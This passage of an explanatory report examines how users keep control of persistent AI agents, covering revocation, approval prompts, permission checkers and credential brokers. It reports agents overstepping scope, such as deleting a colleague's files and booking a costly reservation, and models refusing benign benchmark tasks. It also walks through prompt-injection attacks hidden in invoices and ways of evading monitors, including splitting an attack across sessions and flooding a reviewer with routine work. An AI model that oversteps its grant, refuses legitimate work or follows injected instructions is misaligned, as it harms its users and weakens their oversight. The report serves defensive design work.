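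All three signs of success were accurate, but none covered the queue. A cancellation notice may only mean that a service has tried to cancel. Ending a program doesn't stop tasks it has already handed to other programs. Revoking a token may not affect other tokens derived from it or work that a service accepted earlier. For Dana, shutting down the agent therefore includes disabling its scheduled jobs and checking for messages and payments that other services are still due to send.

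The paper proposes a procedure that first ends the original authority at a recorded moment. Each connected service then blocks new actions under that authority, and the system accounts for every message in transit between services. The system reports that the authority has ended, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient, and it never counts a timeout as success.

In the tests, an already scheduled action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that ended the authority without installing barriers. It was rejected in two runs that ended the authority and installed barriers. But a service that offers no way to query, block or confirm an action can't contribute to a successful result, and Dana can't add these functions to her bank's service.

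An agent may also keep using a token after Dana revokes it, until the service learns of the revocation or the token expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the possible damage grows with the agent's speed. An agent that makes ten requests a second can make 36,000 in the hour before its token expires. A credential limited to 50 operations would stop it after 50, whatever its speed. In simulations, such limits reduced the damage by a factor of 120 in one scenario and 184 in another.

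South also recommends limits on the number of operations, because nobody can guarantee that a revocation reaches every system in time. Such limits suit an agent that makes hundreds of small changes to an advertising budget. They protect Dana less, because her agent works slowly and a single payment could do most of the harm, so she also needs a limit on the amount.

### Renewing permission before each run

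AgentBound, the framework proposed by Kaul and colleagues, divides a standing grant into long-term authorization and short-lived permission to act. The long-term part, which the user signs, identifies the agent and sets its maximum powers, schedule and final expiry date. Its only function is to let the system create a temporary credential at the start of each run, so it can't be used to read mail or pay bills. The temporary credential has narrower powers and refers to the user's current rules.

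If Dana lowers the limit for small bills from 300 to 150 euros on Thursday, Friday's run automatically uses the new limit. If she revokes the long-term part, no new run can start. A thief who copies Friday's credential has only a short time to use it.

AgentBound also checks each action against the temporary credential, the user's rules and a description of what the action does at the receiving website. The strictest result applies, so a later approval can't give the agent a power its credential lacks. OpenClaw 2.0 already checks scheduled jobs against current policy at each run, but AgentBound would also replace the credential.

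The design makes the demanding assumptions that every action passes through AgentBound, the signing keys remain secure, and someone writes suitable rules. Kaul and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks it is meant to prevent, and describe a benchmark but report no results. Even current rules can rest on outdated facts. AgentBound would apply Dana's new limit but wouldn't detect that a supplier had changed banks, and her promise to the accountant would have no effect until she turned it into a rule.

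### Withdrawing one link between agents

Agents can pass authority to other agents, including agents run by other companies. Suppose Dana's agent and her accountant's agent both use the same invoice-checking agent. If Dana withdraws her agent's permission to use the checker, the checker should stop working for her, but it can still work for the accountant.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent these permissions as a graph, with agents as points and each delegation as an arrow. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. The agents that should lose authority when someone withdraws a delegation are

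T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

- G is the graph of all delegations, and e is the one that someone withdraws.
- reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one valid path before the withdrawal.
- reach(G \ {e}) is the same set after removing e.
- The first backslash means "leave out", so T contains the agents that had a path before the withdrawal but have none after it.

In Dana's case, T is empty because the accountant's agent still provides a path to the checker and, through the checker, to the translator. If the accountant had never used the checker, T would contain both the checker and the translator.

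Simpler methods revoke too much access or too little. Disabling everything downstream of the withdrawn link would shut down the checker and the translator for the accountant too. A system that follows links only within one company would fail to disable a translator run by another company, even if the translator's only authority came from Dana.

The researchers tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input, running each 20 times. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA kept the agent enabled and the downstream method disabled it. The method confined to one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have affected another company. The workflows ran real agent software on controlled tasks, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in business use.

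When several permissions are withdrawn at once, the system has to calculate their combined effect. If Dana and the accountant both withdraw permission, either withdrawal alone would leave the checker with another path. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately and then combines the results would disable nothing, even though no valid path remains. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

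VERA's main assumption is that one remaining path is enough, which would be wrong for a task that needs approval from both Dana and the accountant. The checker may also continue serving the accountant, but that doesn't entitle it to finish a job that Dana's agent gave it. Zhu and Wang therefore require the system to link continuing work explicitly to an authority that is still valid on its own.

VERA calculates which agents should lose authority but doesn't notify them. South calls revocation across chains of agents largely unsolved, especially with tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer. When the user revokes the first agent's access, there may be no immediate way to inform the others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a partial safeguard, a rule that a helper's permission can't outlast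 that of the agent that granted it. Every permission in the chain then expires eventually, even if the revocation message gets lost.

### Budgets that start again with each session

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six limits on what a group of agents can do during one session: the length of the delegation chain, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of actions across different areas, and computing cost. A helper inherits the amount its parent has already used, so an agent can't get a fresh budget by creating one. The proof follows one chain of agents at a time. Two helpers working side by side, as in the laptop example, also need a shared count and a gateway that admits their actions one by one.

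The system can also prohibit combinations of individually permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the firm. Muruaga tested this on simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks by inserting an attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send out data or money succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the setting, and in none with it.

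The protection also blocked some legitimate work. The share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval for some actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions. The list of prohibited combinations must be complete. On another benchmark, removing one pair from it raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

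For a persistent agent, the main weakness is that the system loses its record of earlier actions when a session ends. Dana's agent could read a contract at 08:00, save part of it in memory, and email that part to an outsider in a separate session at 16:00, and neither session would contain the prohibited combination. When Muruaga split an attack this way, it was the only one of 24 variants that got through. The paper calls this a known limitation and leaves tracking across sessions to future work.

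The same applies to numerical limits. A limit of two payments per session would allow ten payments if Dana's agent ran five sessions in a day. Her budget would have to be part of the standing grant, with a count that carries over between sessions. Kaul and colleagues' AgentBound has a standing grant, but the grant includes no running total.

### Agents without an owner

A user who stops watching may eventually leave the organisation. Suppose one of Dana's developers, Tom, has connected an agent to the firm's code repository. If the agent uses Tom's own account, closing that account when he leaves also stops the agent, and perhaps work that others depend on. If it uses a shared service account or an API key, the agent may keep running unnoticed. His colleagues may not know why it exists, who should read its reports or whether they can safely turn it off.

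South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing the agent. Revocation ends the agent's current access but may leave its registration and relationships with other services in place. Full removal deletes the agent's identity, tells every connected service to remove the agent's rights, and transfers or closes anything the agent owns. The white paper recommends managing agents through the same systems that companies use for employee accounts, and planning for a change of owner instead of tying an agent to one person's workflow.

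South bases the warning about leftover access on how these systems work and gives no figures on how many agents remain active after their users leave. The answers about credential replacement in Baron's survey suggest weak supervision but don't show how many agents have no owner.

Revocation is of limited use here because it depends on someone remembering that the agent exists. Dana could instead give every standing grant a named owner and an expiry date, and require the owner to renew it. Tom's agent would then stop some months after he left, even if everyone had forgotten it. Expiry dates would sometimes interrupt useful work, and a busy owner might renew every grant without checking it.

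## Does asking the user to approve actions keep the user in control?

Dana could avoid broad standing grants by having the agent ask before it acts. Each payment, email and upload would need her approval, so she wouldn't have to predict months in advance what situations the agent would face. Coding agents made this arrangement familiar. Claude Code, for example, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file.

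Asking for approval stops unwanted harmful actions if the user sees the request, understands what the action will do, has time to judge it, and can refuse without losing the benefit of having an agent. All four conditions are doubtful for a persistent agent.

### Testing the premises

If Dana's agent needs approval at 02:00, either the job waits until morning or something other than Dana decides. Even a user at the keyboard may not be asked to approve every action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings that they could find, and it opened Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft without a prompt while that setting was on. The companies may have changed both products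 since, but Michael and Roesner's general warning still applies: a product that usually asks for approval can appear to give users control that they don't have.

The user also has to understand the request. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a tool's technical name often doesn't show whether it spends money, publishes something or deletes something. Plain wording helps, but it can still omit the detail that matters. Dana would approve "Pay this supplier 280 euros" as she does every month, unaware that the account number changed last week.

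*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can review them. It adds that long use of automation weakens the skills and awareness a reviewer needs, an effect that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Experienced developers already take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

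Phone makers faced a milder version of this problem. Some phone permissions apply once the user installs an app, while others require a prompt when the app needs something, such as the user's location. Yan cites a 2012 study of Android by Felt and colleagues as evidence that people overlook or misunderstand permissions. According to Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, phones now mostly use prompts during use, which work tolerably because an app needs only a handful of resources. But an agent may need many pieces of data for a single request, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

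Refusing an action also disrupts the work, because the task stops or the agent has to find another way. Users who tire of the prompts tend to turn them off rather than stop using the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which lets it do almost anything.

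### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August post. Neither post gives the number of prompts or users behind its figure. The percentages can't show whether people were paying attention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if one in 500 were harmful.

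A better measure is how many harmful requests people stop. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with automatic screening, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might check more carefully when their own files are at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly see more prompts. But even 17% is very low for a safeguard.

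Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented. Many of the rejections probably concerned the design rather than any danger, but they show that people don't approve everything they're shown.

Experienced users also let agents run without approval more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study of all interactive Claude Code use by people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Anyone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user, and may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

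The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. They still supervised the agent, but by watching it work instead of approving actions in advance. That may well be the better method for someone at a screen, but Dana can't use it while she is asleep.

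### An illustration with 200 requests a day

Suppose Dana's agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. Over 100 days, that gives 20,000 requests and 40 harmful ones. Suppose also that Dana performs like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of the harmful requests among the first 50 each day and 5% among the rest. If the harmful requests are spread evenly, 10 fall in the first group and 30 in the second, so she catches

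10 × 0.17 + 30 × 0.05 = 3.2.

Suppose the agent asks for her approval only when an action is irreversible or reaches someone outside the firm, such as a payment, deletion or email. Assume these actions produce 20 requests a day and include 30 of the 40 harmful ones. She never gets past the fiftieth prompt of the day, so she catches 17% of the 30, or 5.1.

| Over 100 days | Dana approves everything | Dana approves only irreversible or outward-facing actions |
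| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests she has to read | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful actions she stops | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Harmful irreversible or outward-facing actions that go ahead | 27.6 | 24.9 |
| Other harmful actions that go ahead | 9.2 | 10 |

Dana stops more harm by reading a tenth as many requests, as long as the selected actions include more than about 47% of the harmful ones. But the improvement is small, and most of the harm goes ahead either way. Selective approval is an effective safeguard only if the shorter list also makes her read more carefully. If she caught 60% of the harmful requests on it, she would stop 18 of the 30.

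Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simulated reviewer whose reliability r falls with the number of requests already reviewed, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In Turan's simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. Each further request lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the simulation was safest when the system referred 64% of actions to the reviewer. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, which is generous because Anthropic's testers usually did.

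An attacker can exploit this tiredness by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system referred most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it referred about a quarter of them, the attack failed until the attacker added roughly 100 harmless ones. Anyone who can email Dana's agent can give it routine work, so an outsider may be able to control how tired she gets.

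### Rules the user sets in advance

With a standing rule, a user can approve or refuse a whole class of requests at once. Yan tested whether people without a software background can protect themselves with such rules. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as adding travel insurance for $12, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away.

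One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on actions that a model had flagged. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Prompts during the day | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent, including setup |
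| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user for flagged actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user for "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The group that set its own rules blocked the least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules let through only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to review them, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

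Yan can't explain why this group approved so much. Having set rules may have made people feel that the remaining requests were safe, but the study didn't test that. The difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically significant after correction, but the difference from the group with a screening model did not. Some approvals may have been sensible. Most participants in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call.

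In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so a participant had approved each one that went ahead. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups. A user's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that a permission system is protecting them.

### Predicting what the user would say

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer for them. Wu and colleagues asked 205 participants which personal data an assistant should share in various situations. Their system combines a person's earlier answers with those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. Accuracy was 66.9% for a person with no history, and having their answers to one to four earlier queries raised it by 10.8%.

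If Dana's agent needed 200 such decisions a day, an accuracy of 85.1% would mean about 30 wrong answers. Some would block harmless sharing, and others would release data she wanted to keep private. The study measured accuracy as agreement with participants' choices, and participants often granted too much or too little, so even a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes. The study covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show how well a predictor would handle payments or deletions.

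*Janus*, by Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, compares six designs for a permission assistant, using software to simulate users' responses. User input improved privacy and security, fatigue affected the results, and no single design was best in every context. Simulation makes the designs easy to compare, but it can't establish how tired or careless real users would be. Zhou and Zhang describe one approach in which the system applies lasting rules first and passes the remaining requests to an assistant that can consult the user.

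### A second model as reviewer

Most Claude Code users now rely on another model to screen the agent's actions. Anthropic began making this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most paid plans on August 14, 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first one blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so the agent's arguments and any instructions hidden in that content can't reach it directly. After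 three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. If there is no screen to ask on, the program ends.

In an early test, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. People caught only six that it missed, and blocking those too would have raised the total to 89.6%.

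That is strong evidence against routine human review of obviously dangerous commands. The harder cases are ordinary actions that the user never authorised. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied such actions in three products. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the LLM-based permission checker approved the proposal.

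During the original tasks, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of such out-of-scope actions. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with stated limits | Authorised actions blocked, without and with stated limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
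| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule prohibiting the action appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, so even a more capable checker couldn't have enforced it. When the researchers gave Claude Code's requests to the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because that model refused to give a verdict in the second check and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more authorised work.

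These results give the best argument for asking the user, which is that Dana knows which files she meant even if she didn't say so. An approval prompt lets her use that knowledge, provided it shows whose files the agent is about to delete and she still reads such prompts.

### What does a click consent to?

For the software, a click on "approve" settles the matter. As evidence of what the user wants, it is worth much less after a hundred similar prompts than after one clear question. In Yan's study, participants approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds once they knew the details, while others may have clicked without much thought, and the record of a click looks the same in both cases. (Whether it makes Dana liable is a separate legal question.)

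Consent to one action also doesn't cover similar actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its early test, the classifier recognised the danger but treated a vague request or an earlier approval as permission for the action. Personal assistants make the same mistake when they act without asking the user first. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to look for open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee.

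Defenders of approval can argue that the prompts are at fault, and that fewer and better ones would restore control. Yan's participants, who had only 18 plain-language prompts to answer, stopped about 60% of unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped under 14% of dangerous commands. The gap gives this argument some support, though the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the technical steps that carry out one decision into a single request, and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold.

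But somebody must then decide which actions need no prompt, and the user approves that policy without foreseeing the cases it will cover. In Yan's study, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", which was reasonable since they didn't know what would come up that day. The sentences that worked so well for Yang and colleagues came from the benchmark's own answers, so whoever wrote them already knew which limits would matter.

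The objection is a reason to keep rules narrow, but not to abandon selective approval, because a user who answers 200 prompts a day has no better foresight and much less attention. Yan proposes that when a user repeatedly approves actions for one recipient, the system offer a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new ones. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. Dana could let the agent pay known suppliers up to 300 euros and require it to ask whenever an account number changes. That would flag the payment to the supplier who switched banks, but only because she had thought of account numbers when she wrote the rule.

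## Which technical designs limit what an agent can do with its access?

Dana's rule that the agent must ask whenever an account number changes protects her only if software outside the model enforces it. If the rule appears only in the agent's instructions, the model can fail to follow it. Researchers have proposed enforcing such limits by controlling tool calls, credentials, the flow of data or the programs running on the computer.

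Suppose Dana tells her agent, "Pay this month's invoice from the printing firm and send a copy to my accountant." The invoice, for 280 euros, arrived as an email attachment. It might contain a hidden instruction to email Dana's customer list to a stranger. It might be a forgery with a criminal's account number. Or it might be a genuine invoice for brochures that never arrived.

### The plan determines the permissions

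What a task needs depends on how the agent does it, so these designs can limit the agent to those needs only after the method is chosen. To pay the printing firm's bill, the agent could search for the firm's latest message and read one attachment, or it could upload Dana's whole mailbox to an online service that finds invoices. Both plans get the bill paid, but the second discloses all of Dana's mail to the service.

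Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan. The agent should look for a plan that meets this condition:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

- g is the goal, here a paid invoice and a copy for the accountant.
- Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach the goal with at least quality q.
- π is one of those plans, and A(π) is the set of permissions it needs.
- G is the set of permissions in Dana's current grant.

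If several plans fit within the grant, the system compares how much each one accesses and discloses, its cost and how much of Dana's time it takes. If none fits, the system can ask her for a specific extension of the grant, offer a less complete result or ask what she meant. The agent may have to explore the mailbox before it knows which plans exist, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and the rest later.

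There may be no least intrusive plan. In one plan, the agent may read sensitive mail on Dana's own computer, while in another it sends a single page to an outside company. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so Dana has to decide which she minds less.

Once the agent has a plan, its access can still be too broad in several ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the tools an agent can see, the tool it needs at the current step, the arguments it may use, the data it gets back and the authority it passes to helpers. For the printing invoice, Dana's agent doesn't need to see the repository tools. It needs the payment tool only after it has found the invoice, and then only for one payee.

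### Rules on every tool call

The most direct way to enforce such limits is to check each tool call before it runs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker follows a policy, a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. Dana's request would go like this:

1. A language model turns her request into a first policy, which allows a search for mail from the printing firm.
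2. The agent finds the invoice. The model proposes a second policy that also allows one payment of 280 euros to the firm and an email to the accountant.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact rules, compares the two policies. The second allows calls that the first did not, so it needs approval.
4. After approval, the agent reads the hidden instruction and tries to email the customer list to a stranger. No rule allows that recipient, so the checker refuses the call and returns an error.
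5. The agent pays the invoice and writes to the accountant.

An update that only removes permissions takes effect without approval. Every automatic change from a policy P to a policy P′ therefore satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. An attacker who fools the model that writes the policies still can't widen them without someone's approval. Approvals were also fairly rare in the tests, since only 6% of updates added permissions.

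Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, attacks hidden in the data succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, though the paper shows this in charts and doesn't give the exact difference.

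In these tests, software approved every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover expansions that someone approves, so the low attack success rates depended on the policy-writing model resisting manipulation. It seems to have done so fairly well, since attacks aimed at that model raised the success rate only slightly. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. But that person knew to reject unrestricted use of sensitive tools, and the people in the approval studies were much less careful.

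A forged account number is harder to stop. If the model copies the number from the invoice into the policy, Progent will allow the fraudulent payment. Dana could add a permanent rule forbidding payments to accounts outside her supplier list, and no policy for a single task could override that rule. She would then have to update the list whenever a supplier really changed banks.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which uses the user's request to determine which operations are permitted and with what arguments. PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attacker's call on AgentDojo and in a separate OpenClaw deployment, a better result than Progent's. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a request can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

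Progent also checks only the calls that pass through it. One version works as a proxy, so a user can add it without changing the agent, but it can't check tools built into the agent. This is a large gap if the agent has a built-in shell. Because Progent checks only calls, it won't stop the invoice from tricking the agent into giving Dana a false summary.

### A broker that keeps the credential

Checking the agent's calls achieves little if the agent can read the bank password and contact the bank without going through the check. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a broker that holds the user's credentials. The agent gets only a session token, which the user's mail service, for example, wouldn't accept.

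To handle Dana's request, the agent first sends the broker its plan, such as reading one message and sending another. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes permit each step, orders them from narrow to broad and calculates the smallest set that covers the plan. Dana then sees a permission prompt like those on a phone and can allow once, always allow or refuse. The broker checks every later call against her answer and forwards permitted calls with her real credential.

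Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to delete the email after paying. Deletion needs a broader permission, so Dana gets a second prompt and can refuse. But if the instruction is to email her customer list to a stranger, MiniScope lets the message through, because she has already allowed sending. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. MiniScope's protection is only as fine-grained as the scopes it uses, and Gmail's scopes don't distinguish the accountant from other recipients.

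The MiniScope paper tests how well the system chooses permissions for invented requests to ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and compares it with language models doing the same job. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set of permissions in 70 to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20 to 34%. MiniScope's own answers served as the standard, so it was guaranteed a perfect score. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope picks the lowest-cost set under a cost model, and that its paper doesn't discuss whether another set would be equally good.

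MiniScope increased running time by 1 to 6%. Its confirmation requests were a greater burden on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18 to 60% of cases, depending on the user's habits.

Zhu and colleagues also used their method to audit nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors, and found that six requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra permissions included changing and deleting mail, although the connector was presented as read-only. The audit dates from 2025, and both companies may have corrected their connectors since.

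*SUDP* (2026) describes a stricter broker, called a custodian. Dana would sign an approval for one exact operation, such as "pay 280 euros to this account". The custodian would check her signature, make the payment with the stored credential and treat the approval as used, so the agent could trigger the payment but would have nothing to reuse afterwards. The payment service wouldn't have to change, because it would still receive the kind of credential it already accepts.

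The drawback is that the user must sign each operation, which leads to the same fatigue seen in the approval studies. A broker also holds many credentials in one place, so although Dana's agent can no longer leak them, a break-in at the broker could expose them all.

### Tokens that only get narrower

Suppose Dana's agent hands the payment to a helper agent. With ordinary OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token's permissions, according to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities. To save time, an agent may pass on the token it already has. Muruaga notes that OAuth can record who delegated to whom, but that this record doesn't reduce the authority at each step.

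Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key.

1. The payment service issues a token with an identifier and the code s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). Only the service knows the key K.
2. Dana's agent adds "only to the printing firm" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only to the printing firm").
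3. It adds "at most 280 euros" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most 280 euros").
4. It gives the helper the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁.
5. When the helper asks for a payment, the service recalculates the codes from K. If the result matches s₂, it checks the payment against both restrictions.

The helper can add a third restriction in the same way. It can't remove the 280-euro limit, because producing a valid code for the shorter list requires s₁. Dana's agent did all this without contacting the service.

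Whoever checks a macaroon needs the secret key, so the method works best within one company or among services that trust each other. *AIP* also describes the restrictions as too simple for budgets, time limits and conditions on a tool's arguments. This overstates the problem with time limits, since *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* mentions an expiry time as a typical restriction, though it applies to the whole token. The criticism is fair for budgets, because a helper that uses the token twice can pay 280 euros twice unless the service keeps a count.

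Macaroons also rely on the agent to add restrictions when it passes them on. If a hidden instruction leads Dana's agent to add none, the helper gets all the access the agent had. Google DeepMind still builds on macaroons in its 2026 proposal for delegation between agents because they make it easy to narrow access.

### Keys in hardware and signed mandates

A thief who copies a macaroon can use it from another computer, within its restrictions. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes to prevent this with keys that never leave a security chip. The idea comes from passkeys, which let people log in without a password. But passkeys require a gesture, such as a fingerprint, at each login, which an agent working at night can't provide.

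To set up the payment service, a program separate from the agent would create a key in the chip in Dana's computer, for use only with that service. Dana would then sign a mandate with the passkey on her phone. The mandate would specify the permitted services and actions, which actions need her fresh approval, whether the agent may pass on part of its authority, and when the mandate expires.

When the agent tries to pay the printing firm, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. The payment service verifies the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the key. If the mandate requires fresh approval, Dana's phone shows this payment, and her signature approves only that payment. The software running the agent, not the model, reports which website the connection goes to, so a fake payment site can't obtain a signature for the real one.

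The problem Ganesan wants to solve is common. He cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. He also describes malicious software packages that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. The thieves could not have used keys that were locked in hardware.

Nobody has fully built the design, so there are no figures for its speed, cost or resistance to attack. It assumes that no attacker has administrator rights on Dana's computer. A tricked agent could still misuse any service its mandate covers. For services that don't support the scheme, the authenticator would fetch an ordinary token and hide it from the model.

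### Tracking where data came from

Rules and tokens restrict what the agent does, but not what influences its decisions. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues from 2025, keeps outsiders' text away from the model that plans the work. Under CaMeL, Dana's request would run as follows:

1. A planning model sees her sentence and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, pays the firm and sends the copy.
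2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records that the amount came from the invoice and can check this history against a policy before each tool call.

The hidden instruction reaches only the second model, so it can't add a step that emails the customer list. It can still make that model return a false amount or account number, which the program would then use. To prevent this, Dana also needs a policy on data, such as requiring account numbers to come from her supplier list, not from an email.

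In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models in October. They divided AgentDojo's tasks among several cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no data policies. They ran 949 attacks on each model, with and without the protection.

| Model | Successful attacks, without and with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
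| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% |

Fable 5 often refused tasks that contained no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

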